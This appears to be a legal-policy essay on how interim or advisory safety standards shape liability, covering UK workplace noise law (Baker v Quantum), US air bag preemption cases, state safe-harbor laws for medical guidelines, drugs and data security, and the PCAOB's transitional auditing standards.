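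He admitted that it was unattractive to treat employers with safety departments and medical officers worse than those who "wallow in relative ignorance". Lord Mance thought the distinction wrong in this case. The two companies had discovered nothing new, but had read the same published material as everyone else and decided sooner that something should be done. In his view, the judge was in effect blaming them for acting on their own initiative but not going far enough. Lord Dyson replied that large companies with the resources to look behind the Code had concluded that its limit was no longer acceptable, which was enough to make them liable. Lord Mance's view did not win a majority, and the 1985 date stood.

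The distinction gives a company some reason not to investigate, because once it finds that the guidance is inadequate, its time to act starts running. The test in *Stokes* limits this incentive, since it also covers what an employer ought to know. But the courts did not readily find that a company knew more than average. Quantum's insurance and risk manager knew about the 1982 draft, and in 1983 Midland Insurance surveyed one of the group's factories and suggested ear protection above 87 dB(A). The trial judge still found that the company had only average knowledge, and the Supreme Court accepted his finding.

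### The dissents

Lord Kerr and Lord Clarke would have held all the employers negligent from the late 1970s. Lord Kerr's main argument was that a prudent employer who was supposed to know the Code's limit was also supposed to know the warning printed with it, and so could not rely on the limit alone. He thought the Code, which called for action, was "certainly not a blueprint for inaction". Employers also owed a duty to the minority of workers who were unusually easy to injure, even if nobody could identify them in advance.

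After 1976 employers could estimate the size of that minority. One table the trial judge used compared people exposed to 85 dB(A) for thirty years with people of the same age who had not worked in noise. In the tenth of each group with the poorest hearing, the exposed people had lost about 3.5 decibels more. The judge also found that cost never justified failing to offer ear protectors at noise levels below 90 dB(A), and nobody challenged that finding.

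Lord Kerr was equally unimpressed by the engineers. One had agreed that his advice addressed how to comply with the Code, not how to avoid foreseeable harm. Lord Kerr thought it remarkable that an employer could escape liability because it had asked its expert the wrong question. Lord Clarke, who had at first been inclined to side with the employers, added that the science had scarcely changed since 1970 and that the only change was in how much risk industry and regulators were willing to disregard.

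Lord Mance answered that the statistics showed no clear level below which employers need not act. For sixty-year-olds exposed for forty years, BS 5330 implied that noise added about 6 percentage points to the share with impaired hearing at 86 dB(A), 5 at 85 and 4 at 84. An employer required to act on every such figure would have had to protect workers at levels down to 80 dB(A), where British law did not require employers even to offer protection until 2005. The tables also tended to overstate the harm below 90 dB(A), and the engineers knew of no employer that had used them. Lord Saville, the third judge in the majority, thought the opposing view relied heavily on hindsight.

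The dissenters are more persuasive on cost and risk. Ear protectors were cheap, employers had notice of the danger, and the trial judge had found that the risk was minimal below 85 dB(A) but accelerated above it, so 85 was a defensible threshold. The majority's case is stronger on what an ordinary company could reasonably have known to do. In *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand refused to accept a trade's own slowness as an excuse, but the knitting companies were following the government, whose inspectors kept directing them to the code's limit.

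The Solicitors Journal's *Factory fit* reported that employers and insurers welcomed the ruling as a victory for common sense, but found it unsatisfactory in some crucial areas. The ruling's practical effect went well beyond Mrs Baker's case. In *Noise-induced hearing loss at Supreme Court*, Cetnik and Keen, whose law firm had acted for one of the employers, advised insurers that an average employer would not be in breach for unprotected exposure below 90 dB(A) before 1990. Decades after it was introduced as advice to factories, the limit had become a cutoff for handling claims.

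### Approved Codes of Practice

The 1972 Code had no special legal status. Parliament created a stronger kind of code in the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*. Section 16 allows the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, to approve a code that gives practical guidance on a legal duty, but the HSE must first consult other public bodies and obtain a minister's consent. A 1981 proposal for noise regulations with their own Approved Code was not adopted.

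In criminal trials, Section 17 creates a rebuttable presumption against anyone who departs from an Approved Code. For example, regulations might require a factory to keep a machine's guard in working order, while an Approved Code calls for weekly inspections of the guard. If the prosecutor proves that the factory skipped the inspections, the court must take the failure to maintain the guard as proved unless the factory satisfies the court that it met the duty in another way, perhaps with a sensor that stops the machine when the guard fails.

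The presumption does not apply in a civil claim. Under section 17, breaking an Approved Code does not by itself make anyone liable in civil or criminal proceedings. A judge hearing an injured worker's negligence claim must still decide what a reasonable and prudent employer would have done, using the code as evidence.

Section 17 covers only departures from a code and gives no express defense to those who follow it. But HSE accepts in its guidance for inspectors, *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases and the use of good practice* (2003), that following an Approved Code is enough to comply with the law on the specific matters the code covers.

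The Act also helps prevent an outdated code from remaining the legal standard. Its references to an Approved Code mean the code as currently revised, and HSE can withdraw approval from a stated date after consultation and with the minister's consent. A prosecutor therefore cannot use the presumption to enforce a superseded edition against later conduct. But codes can still go out of date if nobody revises them. *Reclaiming health*, a UK Government review of safety law, found that some Approved Codes were out of date and others too long, technical and complex. It recommended that HSE review them all.

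### Relevant good practice and safety cases

Much of British safety law requires companies to reduce risks to "as low as reasonably practicable", which means weighing each risk against the trouble, time and money needed to control it. *ALARP "at a glance"*, HSE's introduction for new staff, explains that HSE can decide the great majority of cases by referring to established good practice.

"Good practice" here means a standard that HSE has recognized as satisfying the law when a company applies it properly to a relevant case. Approved Codes and HSE's own guidance qualify, and HSE may also recognize engineering standards, trade associations' guidance and even unwritten custom. Inspectors expect companies to follow relevant good practice as a minimum, but a company may use another method if it can show that the risks are no greater. Nonbinding advice can therefore set the baseline for a regulator's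 decision before anyone is injured or sues.

For many ordinary hazards, meeting the baseline is also enough. HSE is stricter about high hazards, where one event could harm many people and the published standards may not cover every circumstance. The company must work through its possible accidents, apply the relevant good practice, then look for other ways to reduce the risk and adopt any that are reasonably practicable. Where the consequences could be severe, HSE gives more weight to sound engineering than to arguments that failure is unlikely.

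Operators of offshore oil and gas installations must make this argument in a safety case. Under HSE's guidance on *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, the operator's demonstration is deficient if further measures to reduce risk are reasonably practicable. A safety case that shows only compliance with published guidance may therefore fail. HSE acknowledged in *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a note on high-hazard industries that it has since withdrawn, that good practice might not exist for some hazards covered by safety cases, or might be too narrow. Most guidance for onshore industries, for example, did not deal adequately with risks to the public.

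This approach differs sharply from the majority's in *Baker v Quantum*. A knitting company with noise levels below 90 dB(A) did not have to ask who was still at risk, whereas an offshore operator that follows all the relevant guidance must still ask what more it could do. When a standard becomes stricter, HSE expects a company to examine its existing plant and upgrade it where reasonably practicable, and new plant must start from current good practice. *Baker* gave average employers two years after the new terms were generally known, but HSE's guidance sets no general grace period.

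HSE has been slow to change its guidelines for inspectors. It published them in 2001 and made minor updates in 2003. By June 2025, it was reviewing them and directing readers to the National Archives for the old versions (HSE, 2025).

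## The American air bag phase-in

The 1972 Code protected average British employers because judges thought a careful employer could rely on it. A transitional U.S. rule on car safety protected manufacturers more strongly, because it defeated a claim before any jury could consider whether the manufacturer had been careful. In *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co., Inc.* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court held, five to four, that federal law preempted a claim that a 1987 Honda should have had an air bag. The federal rule for that year was the first stage of a phase-in, and it let Honda build most of its cars without any automatic protection.

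### Standard 208

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 208 sets requirements for protecting car occupants in a crash. The Department of Transportation issues it through the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), under a 1966 statute usually called the Safety Act. In 1967 the department required manual seat belts, but many people did not wear them. From 1970 it tried to require passive restraints, which work without any action by the occupant. The main types were air bags and automatic belts, which move into place when the door closes.

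The department's experience with ignition interlocks made it cautious. In 1972 it allowed manufacturers to install these devices, which kept a car from starting until the occupant buckled up, instead of passive restraints. The public disliked interlocks so much that Congress soon barred the department from accepting them as a way to comply. In 1981 NHTSA abandoned the passive restraint requirement. Two years later the Supreme Court found that the agency had not justified this decision, partly because it had not considered requiring air bags.

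The replacement rule, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard; Occupant Crash Protection* (1984), required passive restraints in 10 percent of each manufacturer's cars from September 1986, 25 percent from September 1987, 40 percent from September 1988, and every car from September 1989. Manufacturers could use any technology that met the performance requirements. During the phase-in, a car with an air bag or another system that did not rely on belts counted as one and a half cars toward the requirement. A company that built 100,000 cars in the first year could comply by putting automatic belts in 10,000 of them or air bags in 6,667.

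In the rule, the department also promised to drop the passive restraint requirement if, by April 1989, suitable state seat belt laws covered two-thirds of the US population. It believed that laws requiring people to wear seat belts would bring the greatest benefits soonest, at almost no extra cost. No state had such a law in 1983, and NHTSA's *Third Report to Congress* credits the offer with prompting states to pass belt laws. But the Secretary of Transportation never determined that the states had met the condition, as NHTSA later confirmed in a letter, so the full requirement took effect. Manufacturers met or exceeded the yearly percentages.

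The Department of Transportation had considered requiring air bags in every car and rejected it. The Department of Justice's 1999 brief supporting Honda in *Geier v. American Honda* gives the reasons. Some people distrusted air bags and might have disabled them. Manufacturers had done little work on air bags for small cars, where an inflating bag could injure an unbelted child. Air bags were also so expensive that some owners might not replace them after a crash. A mixture of devices would let buyers choose, encourage manufacturers to invent better systems, and produce data on which kind worked best. In 1984 only Mercedes-Benz was selling cars with air bags in the United States.

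The department had separate reasons for phasing in the requirement. A single deadline would have had to give manufacturers time to redesign every model, whereas a phase-in put passive restraints in some cars sooner. It also made manufacturers more likely to choose air bags, because these took longer to design into a car than automatic belts. And it gave the department time to gather evidence and overcome public resistance.

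### The claim against Honda

In January 1992 Alexis Geier drove a 1987 Honda Accord into a tree in Washington, D.C. She was wearing her manual seat belt but was seriously injured. She and her parents sued American Honda, arguing that the car's design was negligent and defective because it did not also include a driver's air bag. The car had no passive restraint, which was lawful during the first year of the phase-in.

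Justice Breyer, writing for the majority, began with the Safety Act's preemption clause, which prohibits a state from having a "safety standard" that differs from the federal standard on the same aspect of a vehicle's performance. A jury's verdict could count as such a standard, since it establishes what a safe car needs. But the Act also has a savings clause, under which compliance with a federal standard "does not exempt any person from any liability under common law". If the preemption clause covered jury verdicts, the savings clause would preserve almost no common-law claims. Breyer therefore read the preemption clause as covering only state statutes and regulations, and the Geiers' claim survived this step.

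The Geiers argued that the savings clause also protected their claim from conflict preemption. Breyer disagreed. He read the clause to mean that a manufacturer cannot escape liability merely by showing that it complied with a federal standard. A claim that would defeat the purpose of a federal rule would still be preempted.

Two examples from the Department of Justice brief show the difference. The federal brake standard did not require antilock brakes, but the regulator had never decided that requiring them would be bad for safety. A jury could therefore find a car defective for lacking them, and the savings clause would prevent the manufacturer from using its compliance as a complete defense. Another standard required windshields to stay in place during a crash. If a jury could find a windshield defective because it did not pop out, a manufacturer could not satisfy both the jury and the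 regulator. The Department of Justice argued that Congress could not have meant to preserve that kind of claim.

Finally, the Court had to decide whether the Geiers' claim conflicted with Standard 208. Honda could have obeyed both the standard and a duty to install air bags, since the standard allowed them in every car. But state law also gives way if it obstructs the purposes of a federal rule. Breyer found that the department had deliberately sought a mixture of devices and a gradual introduction, rather than setting a bare minimum.

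A verdict for the Geiers would have rested on a duty to install air bags in all similar cars. To comply, manufacturers would have had to choose air bags over automatic belts and put them in every such car sold in the District of Columbia, at a time when the federal rule required passive restraints in only a tenth of their cars nationwide. The duty would have removed both the choice of restraint and the phase-in, so federal law preempted it.

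The Geiers replied that a damages award would not necessarily change what manufacturers built. The Department of Justice answered that if manufacturers had foreseen large awards in 1984, they would probably have installed air bags in all their cars. The Geiers also pointed out that their car had no passive restraint at all, so their claim hardly threatened the variety of restraints. The department responded that they had sued over the lack of an air bag, not the lack of any passive restraint, and could win only if every 1987 car without an air bag was defective.

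### The dissent

Justice Stevens, joined by Justices Souter, Thomas and Ginsburg, objected that the majority had inferred a ban on lawsuits from the history of air bag regulation and the commentary published with an interim regulation, although neither Congress nor the department had written one down. Stevens thought that if the department wanted to block lawsuits, it should have proposed that in a formal rule and let the states and the public comment.

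He also denied that there was a conflict. The yearly percentages were minimums, and the extra credit for air bags showed that the department wanted more of them. If fear of lawsuits had made manufacturers install air bags faster, that would have served the Safety Act's main purpose of reducing deaths and injuries.

The dissent has the stronger argument on the text of the rule. The Safety Act defines a federal standard as a "minimum standard", and a manufacturer reading only the percentages would not have learned that they also limited its liability. But the majority is more persuasive about the department's intentions, since the department had considered an air bag requirement and explained at length why it would be premature. The result was harsh for people injured in cars that the phase-in had not yet reached. They could not recover damages for the lack of an air bag, even if a jury would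 have found that a careful manufacturer would have installed one.

Stevens also relied on the courts' traditional presumption that Congress does not mean to displace state law. Raeker-Jordan (2003), in *A Study in Judicial Sleight of Hand*, asked whether the decision had eradicated that presumption. Several lower courts began to treat almost any choice that a federal safety standard gave manufacturers as a bar to lawsuits, until the Supreme Court corrected them in a case about seat belts.

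### Rear seat belts

In 2002 another vehicle hit the Williamson family's 1993 Mazda minivan head-on. Thanh Williamson, who was in a rear aisle seat with only a lap belt, died. Delbert and Alexa, who had lap-and-shoulder belts, survived. The family sued Mazda for not installing a lap-and-shoulder belt in Thanh's seat. The 1989 version of Standard 208 required those belts in rear seats next to the doors but let manufacturers choose between them and lap belts for middle and aisle seats. The California courts dismissed the claim because, as in *Geier*, a verdict for the family would take away that choice.

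The U.S. Supreme Court's *Williamson v. Mazda Motor of America, Inc.* (2011) reversed that decision, and none of the eight justices who took part dissented. Breyer, again writing for the Court, agreed that the lawsuit would restrict Mazda's choice. But he held that this mattered only if preserving the choice was a significant objective of the regulation. He compared the department's reasons for the two rules:

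| Issue | Air bags, 1984 | Belts in rear middle and aisle seats, 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Public acceptance | The department feared a backlash | It expected people used to shoulder belts in front to wear them in the rear |
| Safety | Air bags could injure some occupants, particularly children | Lap-and-shoulder belts would be safer than lap belts |
| Variety | The department wanted a mixture of devices | It had no interest in a mixture |
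| Cost | Owners might not pay to replace a used air bag | Installation was expensive, but costs were falling |
| Government's view of the lawsuit | It conflicted with the standard | It did not conflict |

The department had left manufacturers a choice in 1989 mainly because it thought lap-and-shoulder belts in the middle and aisle seats would not be worth their cost. It also worried a little that a belt across the aisle would get in passengers' way, but encouraged manufacturers to solve that problem. Breyer reasoned that most federal safety rules involve a judgment about cost. If such a judgment were enough to block a lawsuit, he argued, nearly every federal minimum would become a maximum, and the savings clause would mean very little.

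Under *Williamson*, a regulator's fully considered judgment about cost would not normally preempt a claim, but a defendant could still ask the court to defer to that judgment, as Geistfeld recommends.

Justice Sotomayor wrote separately to stress that *Geier* does not bar a lawsuit every time an agency gives manufacturers options. Justice Thomas, who had dissented in *Geier*, agreed with the result. *Opinion analysis* (Beck, 2011) explained that he thought the Court should go further and abolish preemption based on a law's "purposes and objectives," which he considered subjective.

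### When an interim rule blocks a claim

Together, the two decisions mean that an interim rule blocks a negligence or product claim if the rule has the force of law, if gradual introduction or a choice of methods is itself a significant federal policy, and if the duty the claimant wants to impose would obstruct that policy. A rule does not block a claim merely because it is temporary or because the regulator expects to require more later. For example, if a regulator phases in a requirement only because suppliers cannot make enough parts, and does not mind if some companies move faster, a jury could still find that a particular company should have done so.

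The Court identified the policy from the rule's history, the agency's explanation when it issued the rule, and the government's position in the lawsuit. An agency's explanation of why its rule is gradual can therefore make preemption more or less likely. In *Geier* the Court inferred the conflict from the rule's purposes, whereas Hurwitz and Lu expect courts to give up the final decision on liability only when legislation or regulation "expressly" tells them to.

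The protection in *Geier* covered only cars built under the 1984 rule. After Congress passed a law on air bags in 1991, the department required them for the driver and the right front passenger in all new cars from the 1998 model year, so a manufacturer could not use the choice allowed by the 1984 rule to justify leaving them out of a 1998 car. The Supreme Court decided *Geier* after that requirement had taken effect, but it applied the version of Standard 208 that was in force when Honda built the car.

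Guidance ordinarily would not preempt conflicting state law because it lacks the force of law. Conflict preemption rests on the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, which makes federal law prevail over state law. The Department of Justice brief relied on *City of New York v. FCC* (1988), in which the Supreme Court held that an agency's "statutorily authorized regulations" preempt state law that conflicts with them or frustrates their purposes. Standard 208 met that description because Congress had directed the Secretary to issue safety standards and manufacturers had to obey them.

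A federal appeals court applied this distinction in *Fellner v. Tri-Union Seafoods* (2008). A woman who said canned tuna had given her mercury poisoning sued the company for failing to warn her. The company relied on the Food and Drug Administration's advice to consumers about mercury in fish and on a letter in which the agency opposed state-mandated warnings. The court let the claim proceed because neither document had the force of law.

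Nonbinding documents can still help show a binding rule's purpose, as the department's commentary did in *Geier*, but they cannot preempt a claim without such a rule. If an American agency had issued the 1972 noise Code as advice, an employer could have shown it to the jury as evidence of reasonable care, but could not have used it to get the claim dismissed as preempted.

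## Statutes that reward compliance: doctors, drugs and data security

Guidance can't preempt a claim by itself, but a state legislature can pass a law protecting defendants who follow it. Maine did this in 1990 for doctors who followed certain practice guidelines, Michigan in 1995 for makers of federally approved drugs, and Ohio in 2018 for businesses that base their data security on a recognized framework. Doctors in Maine hardly ever used their state's protection, while Michigan's law blocked lawsuits over approved drugs for more than 25 years.

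### Maine's practice guidelines

A practice guideline recommends how doctors should diagnose or treat a particular condition. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in *Medical Malpractice* (1993) that the United States had more than 1,300 guidelines. Doctors had written most of them as advice for other doctors. In most states, a party could use a guideline in court only alongside an expert's testimony. Doctors therefore could not be sure what standard an expert would apply, and many practiced defensive medicine, ordering unnecessary tests to protect themselves.

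Maine hoped to reduce defensive medicine by setting the standard of care in advance. *An Act to Establish the Rural Medical Access Program* (1990) set up committees for anesthesiology, emergency medicine, and obstetrics and gynecology, and the legislature added radiology in 1991. Doctors held about two-thirds of the seats, and the rest went to representatives of patients, insurers and other interests. The committees mostly chose guidelines from national medical societies, sometimes adapting them to local hospitals, and the state licensing boards issued them as rules. GAO counted twenty of these rules, on subjects such as monitoring patients under anesthesia, cesarean delivery and mammography.

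One of the two guidelines for emergency medicine specified when a neck X-ray was necessary. When an ambulance brought in a car crash victim strapped to a board, doctors usually X-rayed the neck whatever their examination showed, because they feared a lawsuit. But a conscious patient with no neck pain or neurological signs is very unlikely to have a fracture. A doctor who followed the guideline and skipped the X-ray would have a defense if the patient sued.

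Doctors chose whether to join, and the project could start in a specialty only if at least half of the specialty's doctors joined. According to GAO, participation ranged from 87 percent of eligible radiologists to 92 percent of emergency physicians. A participating doctor could raise compliance as an affirmative defense without an expert to establish the standard, but had to prove that the treatment was consistent with the guideline. The patient could then offer evidence that it was not.

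Only the doctor or the doctor's employer could introduce the project's guidelines, so a patient could not use them to show negligence unless the doctor had brought them up first. Supporters believed doctors would not give up defensive tests without protection from lawsuits. A representative of Maine's trial lawyers objected that an injured patient might lose a claim in Maine that would succeed in New York.

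The restriction covered only the versions adopted for the project. A patient's expert could presumably still cite the national guideline that a committee had copied its version from, so the restriction probably protected doctors less than it appeared to.

### Why the defense went unused

The defense applied to claims arising in or after January 1992. Five years later, insurers had reported only one claim in which a participating doctor invoked a guideline, according to *Medical Malpractice*, Mello and Kachalia's 2016 review for the commission that advises Congress on Medicare. Even after the legislature extended the project by three years, its supporters knew of no court case in which a doctor had used the defense. The legislature later repealed the defense, according to the history note in the Maine Legislature's *Application to professional negligence claims*.

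The project's guidelines covered only 3 to 4 percent of medical practice in the state, according to an estimate cited by Mello and Kachalia, and any one doctor is seldom sued. The count may also miss some of the effect. Maine requires a screening panel to review malpractice claims before trial. Lawyers told GAO that a panel's finding of compliance would discourage patients from pursuing their claims, but nobody could show that this had happened.

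Defense lawyers were another obstacle, because they and the insurers, not the doctors, decided how to fight a claim. Many preferred to present the defendant to a jury as a thoughtful doctor rather than someone following a checklist, and were reluctant to test an untried statute on appeal. Before the project began, Medical Mutual, a leading malpractice insurer in the state, sent its doctors the opinions of several defense lawyers. One predicted "check-list litigation (and perhaps check-list medicine)". The company worried that courts would eventually let patients use the guidelines too.

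The project had little effect on treatment. A federal evaluation compared obstetric care in Maine before and after it began, and with care in Vermont and New Hampshire. Cesarean rates fell among participating doctors, but they fell at least as much in the comparison groups. Participants improved more than others in following the guideline on fetal distress, but the evaluators did not measure whether babies did better. Only 38 percent of the Maine doctors surveyed thought the project had reduced their malpractice risk, and one in five had changed their practice because of it.

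Many doctors said they already followed the guidelines, which helps explain both results. Because courts defer to professional custom, a doctor who followed a mainstream guideline already had a good defense to a negligence claim. The statute made that defense easier to prove, but it protected little conduct that had previously risked liability.

Other states had similar trouble. Florida started a project on cesarean deliveries in 1994, but only 20 percent of obstetricians joined, and by January 1998 its evaluators knew of no doctor who had invoked a guideline. A 1992 Minnesota law offered an absolute defense to doctors who followed approved guidelines. The state did not renew the program and now keeps guidelines written by local review committees out of malpractice trials. Kentucky kept a narrower rule, which presumes reasonable care by those who follow approved guidelines when treating workplace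 injuries.

### How guidelines affect malpractice claims

Guidelines can be used in a malpractice case even without a safe harbor, and patients seem to use them more than doctors do. Hyams and colleagues (1995), in *Practice Guidelines and Malpractice Litigation*, reviewed 259 claims opened at two insurance companies between 1990 and 1992. The sample included every obstetric and anesthesia claim and a random selection of the rest. Guidelines played a part in seventeen claims, counting against the doctor in twelve and in the doctor's favor in four.

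Hyams and colleagues also surveyed 960 malpractice lawyers, and 578 replied. The lawyers reported that, once a suit had begun, guidelines helped to implicate the doctor in 54 percent of cases and to clear the doctor in about 23 percent. But they also said they often decided not to sue when a guideline favored the doctor. The insurers' files would not show claims that lawyers had turned away, so the ratio of twelve to four probably understates how much guidelines protect doctors. Maine's one-way rule barred the use of guidelines against doctors, which was the more common use in the insurers' files.

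Oregon later considered its own safe harbor. *Greatest impact of safe harbor rule may be to improve patient safety* (Kachalia et al., 2014) estimates its effect using 266 malpractice claims that insurers closed between 2002 and 2009. If the law had protected doctors who followed designated guidelines, the result would have changed in the doctor's favor in only 1 percent of those claims.

*Carilion Medical Center*, a set of grant summaries from the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, which funded the work, covers a larger set of 907 claims. A guideline applied in only 133 of them, about 15 percent. Mello and Kachalia add that doctors who had followed an applicable guideline had usually won anyway. Few claims met all three conditions needed for a safe harbor to change the outcome: a guideline existed, the doctor followed it, and the patient would otherwise have been paid.

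KevinMD (2014), a website for physicians, reported that applying guidelines would have turned three claims in the doctor's favor and fourteen against. In those fourteen, a doctor had harmed a patient by departing from a guideline, so they matter only if the law also lets patients use the guidelines, which Maine's did not. In another forty-one cases, the patient would have escaped harm altogether. AHRQ estimated that a safe harbor would likely have saved $4 million in 2008, not counting the cost of running the system.

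The estimate assumes that doctors would have treated their patients exactly as they did, so it can't measure the main benefit supporters hope for. In a survey of more than 2,000 Oregon health care providers, 82 percent said a safe harbor would make them follow guidelines more closely. Maine's experience is a reason to discount that figure, because doctors there joined eagerly but few changed what they did.

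### Michigan's immunity for approved drugs

Michigan's law was much stronger. In 1995, the legislature went beyond the state's rebuttable presumption for other products and gave drug makers and sellers immunity. A drug was not defective, and its maker or seller was not liable, if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved it as safe and effective and both the drug and its label complied with that approval when they left the company's control. A patient could not overcome the immunity by proving that a careful company would have given a stronger warning.

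There were three ways to lose the immunity:

- The company sold the drug after the FDA had withdrawn its approval or ordered it off the market.
- The company intentionally withheld or misrepresented information that it had to give the FDA, and the agency would not have approved the drug, or would have withdrawn its approval, had it known the truth.
- The company bribed an FDA official to obtain or keep the approval.

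In *Taylor v. SmithKline Beecham* (2003), patients who had taken the diet drugs fenfluramine and dexfenfluramine challenged the immunity under the state constitution. They argued that the legislature had handed its power to a federal agency, since each FDA approval would determine who could sue in Michigan. A state appeals court agreed, but the Michigan Supreme Court reversed. It reasoned that the FDA approves drugs for its own purposes and that its decisions have significance independent of Michigan's liability law. The court concluded that the legislature had not delegated its power, because it had decided what legal effect those decisions would have.

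The exception for fraud proved hard to use. In 2001 the U.S. Supreme Court held that federal law preempts state claims for defrauding the FDA, because policing such fraud is the agency's job. The federal appeals court that covers Michigan concluded in *Garcia v. Wyeth-Ayerst* (2004) that a patient could rely on the exception only if the FDA itself had found fraud. The federal appeals court in New York disagreed two years later, in a case brought by Michigan patients who had taken the diabetes drug Rezulin. The Supreme Court reviewed that case but split four to four in 2008, leaving the disagreement unresolved.

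In 2011 a Michigan appeals court held that the immunity also barred the state attorney general's suit to recover public money spent on the painkiller Vioxx. Governor Gretchen Whitmer signed a repeal in December 2023 that took effect in February 2024.

Deferring to the FDA is easier to justify than deferring to most guidance. An approval concerns one product, and the agency grants it after examining clinical trials. Those are close to the conditions under which the 1998 Restatement would occasionally treat compliance as conclusive. But some risks appear only after many more people have taken a drug. Michigan's law protected a company that learned of such a risk before the FDA acted, as long as it reported what the agency required. A court applying the test in *Stokes*, by contrast, would have asked what the company knew.

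### Ohio's data security defense

Ohio's law, often called the Ohio Data Protection Act, took effect on November 2, 2018 (Ohio Revised Code, *Safe harbor requirements*, 2018). It gives a business an affirmative defense against tort claims, such as negligence, alleging that a data breach resulted from a failure to take reasonable security measures. The defense does not cover claims for breach of contract.

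To qualify, a business must have a written security program and actually follow it. The program must include administrative, technical and physical safeguards and must "reasonably conform" to a recognized framework. The Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs* lets most businesses choose one or more of these:

- NIST's general cybersecurity framework
- NIST Special Publication 800-171, written for contractors that hold sensitive government information
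- NIST Special Publications 800-53 and 800-53a, a catalog of security controls and a guide to assessing them
- the federal government's framework for assessing cloud services, known as FedRAMP
- the critical security controls of the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit organization
- the ISO 27000 family of international standards

Businesses subject to certain federal security laws, such as those for health records and financial data, can qualify by complying with all of the relevant law. A business can also rely on the payment card industry's data security standard, but only if it also follows one of the listed frameworks.

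The code does not specify how closely a program must match a framework. Its definition is circular, since a program reasonably conforms if it "reasonably conforms to the current version" of a listed text. The code is more specific about how large a program should be, which depends on the business's size and complexity, its activities, the sensitivity of its information, the cost of security tools, and its resources. A dentist's office and a bank could therefore both conform to the same NIST framework with very different programs.

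A court would weigh several of these factors in an ordinary negligence case. Cost, for example, is the *B* in Hand's formula. A judge who finds a company's security careless may also be reluctant to find that it reasonably conformed. The defense is most useful to a company that can document its choices and show that a breach happened despite them. The defense is affirmative, so the company must prove it. An outside reviewer's report written before the breach would probably help, although the code does not require one.

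The Ohio law does not make companies liable for failing to follow a framework, or give anyone a new right to sue. But unlike Maine's law, it does not stop a claimant from using a framework's text. A customer whose data was stolen could still sue for negligence and offer the NIST framework as evidence of what careful companies do.

Utah in 2021 and Iowa in 2023 also enacted affirmative defenses of their own. Connecticut's 2021 law protects a conforming business only from punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant rather than compensate the victim. Texas enacted a similar limit in 2025 for businesses with fewer than 250 employees.

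### When the text changes

The three laws differ in how much they protect, who can use the official text, and what they do about revisions:

| | Maine, 1990 | Michigan, 1995 | Ohio, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | Affirmative defense | Immunity with narrow exceptions | Affirmative defense |
| Official text | Twenty medical guidelines | FDA approval of a drug and its label | A choice of security frameworks or federal laws |
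| Use by claimants | Only after the doctor introduces it | Cannot defeat the immunity by showing that more care was reasonable | Allowed as ordinary evidence |
| Revision | The state must amend its own rule | New FDA decisions apply to later sales | The business has a year to adopt the new version |

Maine's approach carried the greatest risk of locking in outdated guidelines because the state had copied national guidelines into its own rules. When a medical society changed its guidelines, the defense stayed the same until Maine updated those rules. The obstetrics committee made such an update at least once, in March 1993, when it revised guidelines from November 1991 to match new national standards. But Mello and Kachalia note that critics still blamed outdated guidelines for part of the project's failure. Kachalia and colleagues likewise list selecting and updating guidelines among the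 main obstacles to any medical safe harbor.

Michigan avoided the problem by referring to the FDA's decisions instead of copying them. If the agency required a new warning, a company had to use it on later sales to keep its immunity, and the state did not have to do anything. The new warning did not expose the company to liability for drugs it had already sold with the old approved label.

Ohio also refers to the current version but gives businesses time to catch up. After the issuer publishes a final revision of a framework, a business that follows the framework has one year from the publication date stated in the revision to conform. For the federal laws on the list, the year runs from the date an amendment takes effect. NIST published version 2.0 of its cybersecurity framework on February 26, 2024, so a business relying on that framework alone had until February 26, 2025. An Ohio business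 knows its deadline as soon as the revision appears, whereas the courts in *Baker v Quantum* decided long afterward that employers had two years to adapt to new noise rules.

A business that misses the deadline loses the defense, but that does not prove it was careless, and it can still argue that the old version was adequate. A business that is still within its year can use the defense even if the issuer revised the framework to fix a serious weakness.

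The deadline is looser for a business that combines frameworks. If the issuers revise two or more of them, the business has until one year after the latest publication date to adopt all the revisions. If one framework changes in January and the other in November, the business can keep using the old version of the first for twenty-two months. Read literally, the clause could postpone the deadline again if another revision appeared before the deadline passed.

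The Ohio clause prevents businesses from relying indefinitely on a superseded version, but it can't make an issuer revise a framework on time. The deadline for businesses to adopt a new version runs only from a final revision, not a draft. The code also doesn't specify what happens if an issuer withdraws a framework without replacing it. If a regulator promised to replace its interim guidance within two years and then did nothing, the old text would still be the current version, and a clause like Ohio's would still protect those who followed it.

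The automatic link also lets outside organizations change the conditions of a defense under Ohio law. Several are private, including ISO, the Center for Internet Security and the payment card industry's standards body. The reasoning in *Taylor* would support this arrangement, since these organizations write standards for their own purposes and the legislature decided what legal effect to give them. But *Taylor* concerned a federal agency and does not bind Ohio's courts. A legislature worried about a legal challenge could name a fixed edition instead, but once a new edition came out, the defense would depend on the old one until the legislature amended the law.

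## The "interim" auditing standards of 2003

A clause like Ohio's relies on the issuer to finish its revisions, which can take decades. In April 2003 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors of American public companies, adopted the accounting profession's existing standards on an "initial, transitional basis" while it reviewed them. In early December 2026, 28 of its 51 auditing standards still came from that decision. This history is evidence of how long interim standards can last, but it doesn't show how advice becomes binding, because audit firms had to obey these standards from the start.

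### Why the Board adopted the old standards

An auditor is an outside accountant who examines a company's financial statements and gives an opinion on whether they fairly present its finances. Before 2002, the profession set its own auditing rules through the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), a private association that issued generally accepted auditing standards. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, accepted an audit of a public company only if the auditor's report stated that the audit met those standards. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (the Board) and gave it the power to set auditing standards for public companies, subject to the SEC's approval.

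Companies still had to file audited accounts while the new Board organized itself. The Act therefore let the Board adopt existing professional standards for a transitional period, and let the SEC approve them without the usual rulemaking procedure. In its release of April 18, 2003 (reprinted in AICPA 2004), the Board said it wanted to assure continuity and certainty. It took the standards as they stood on April 16 and made them binding through five rules on auditing, related reports by auditors, quality control, ethics and independence.

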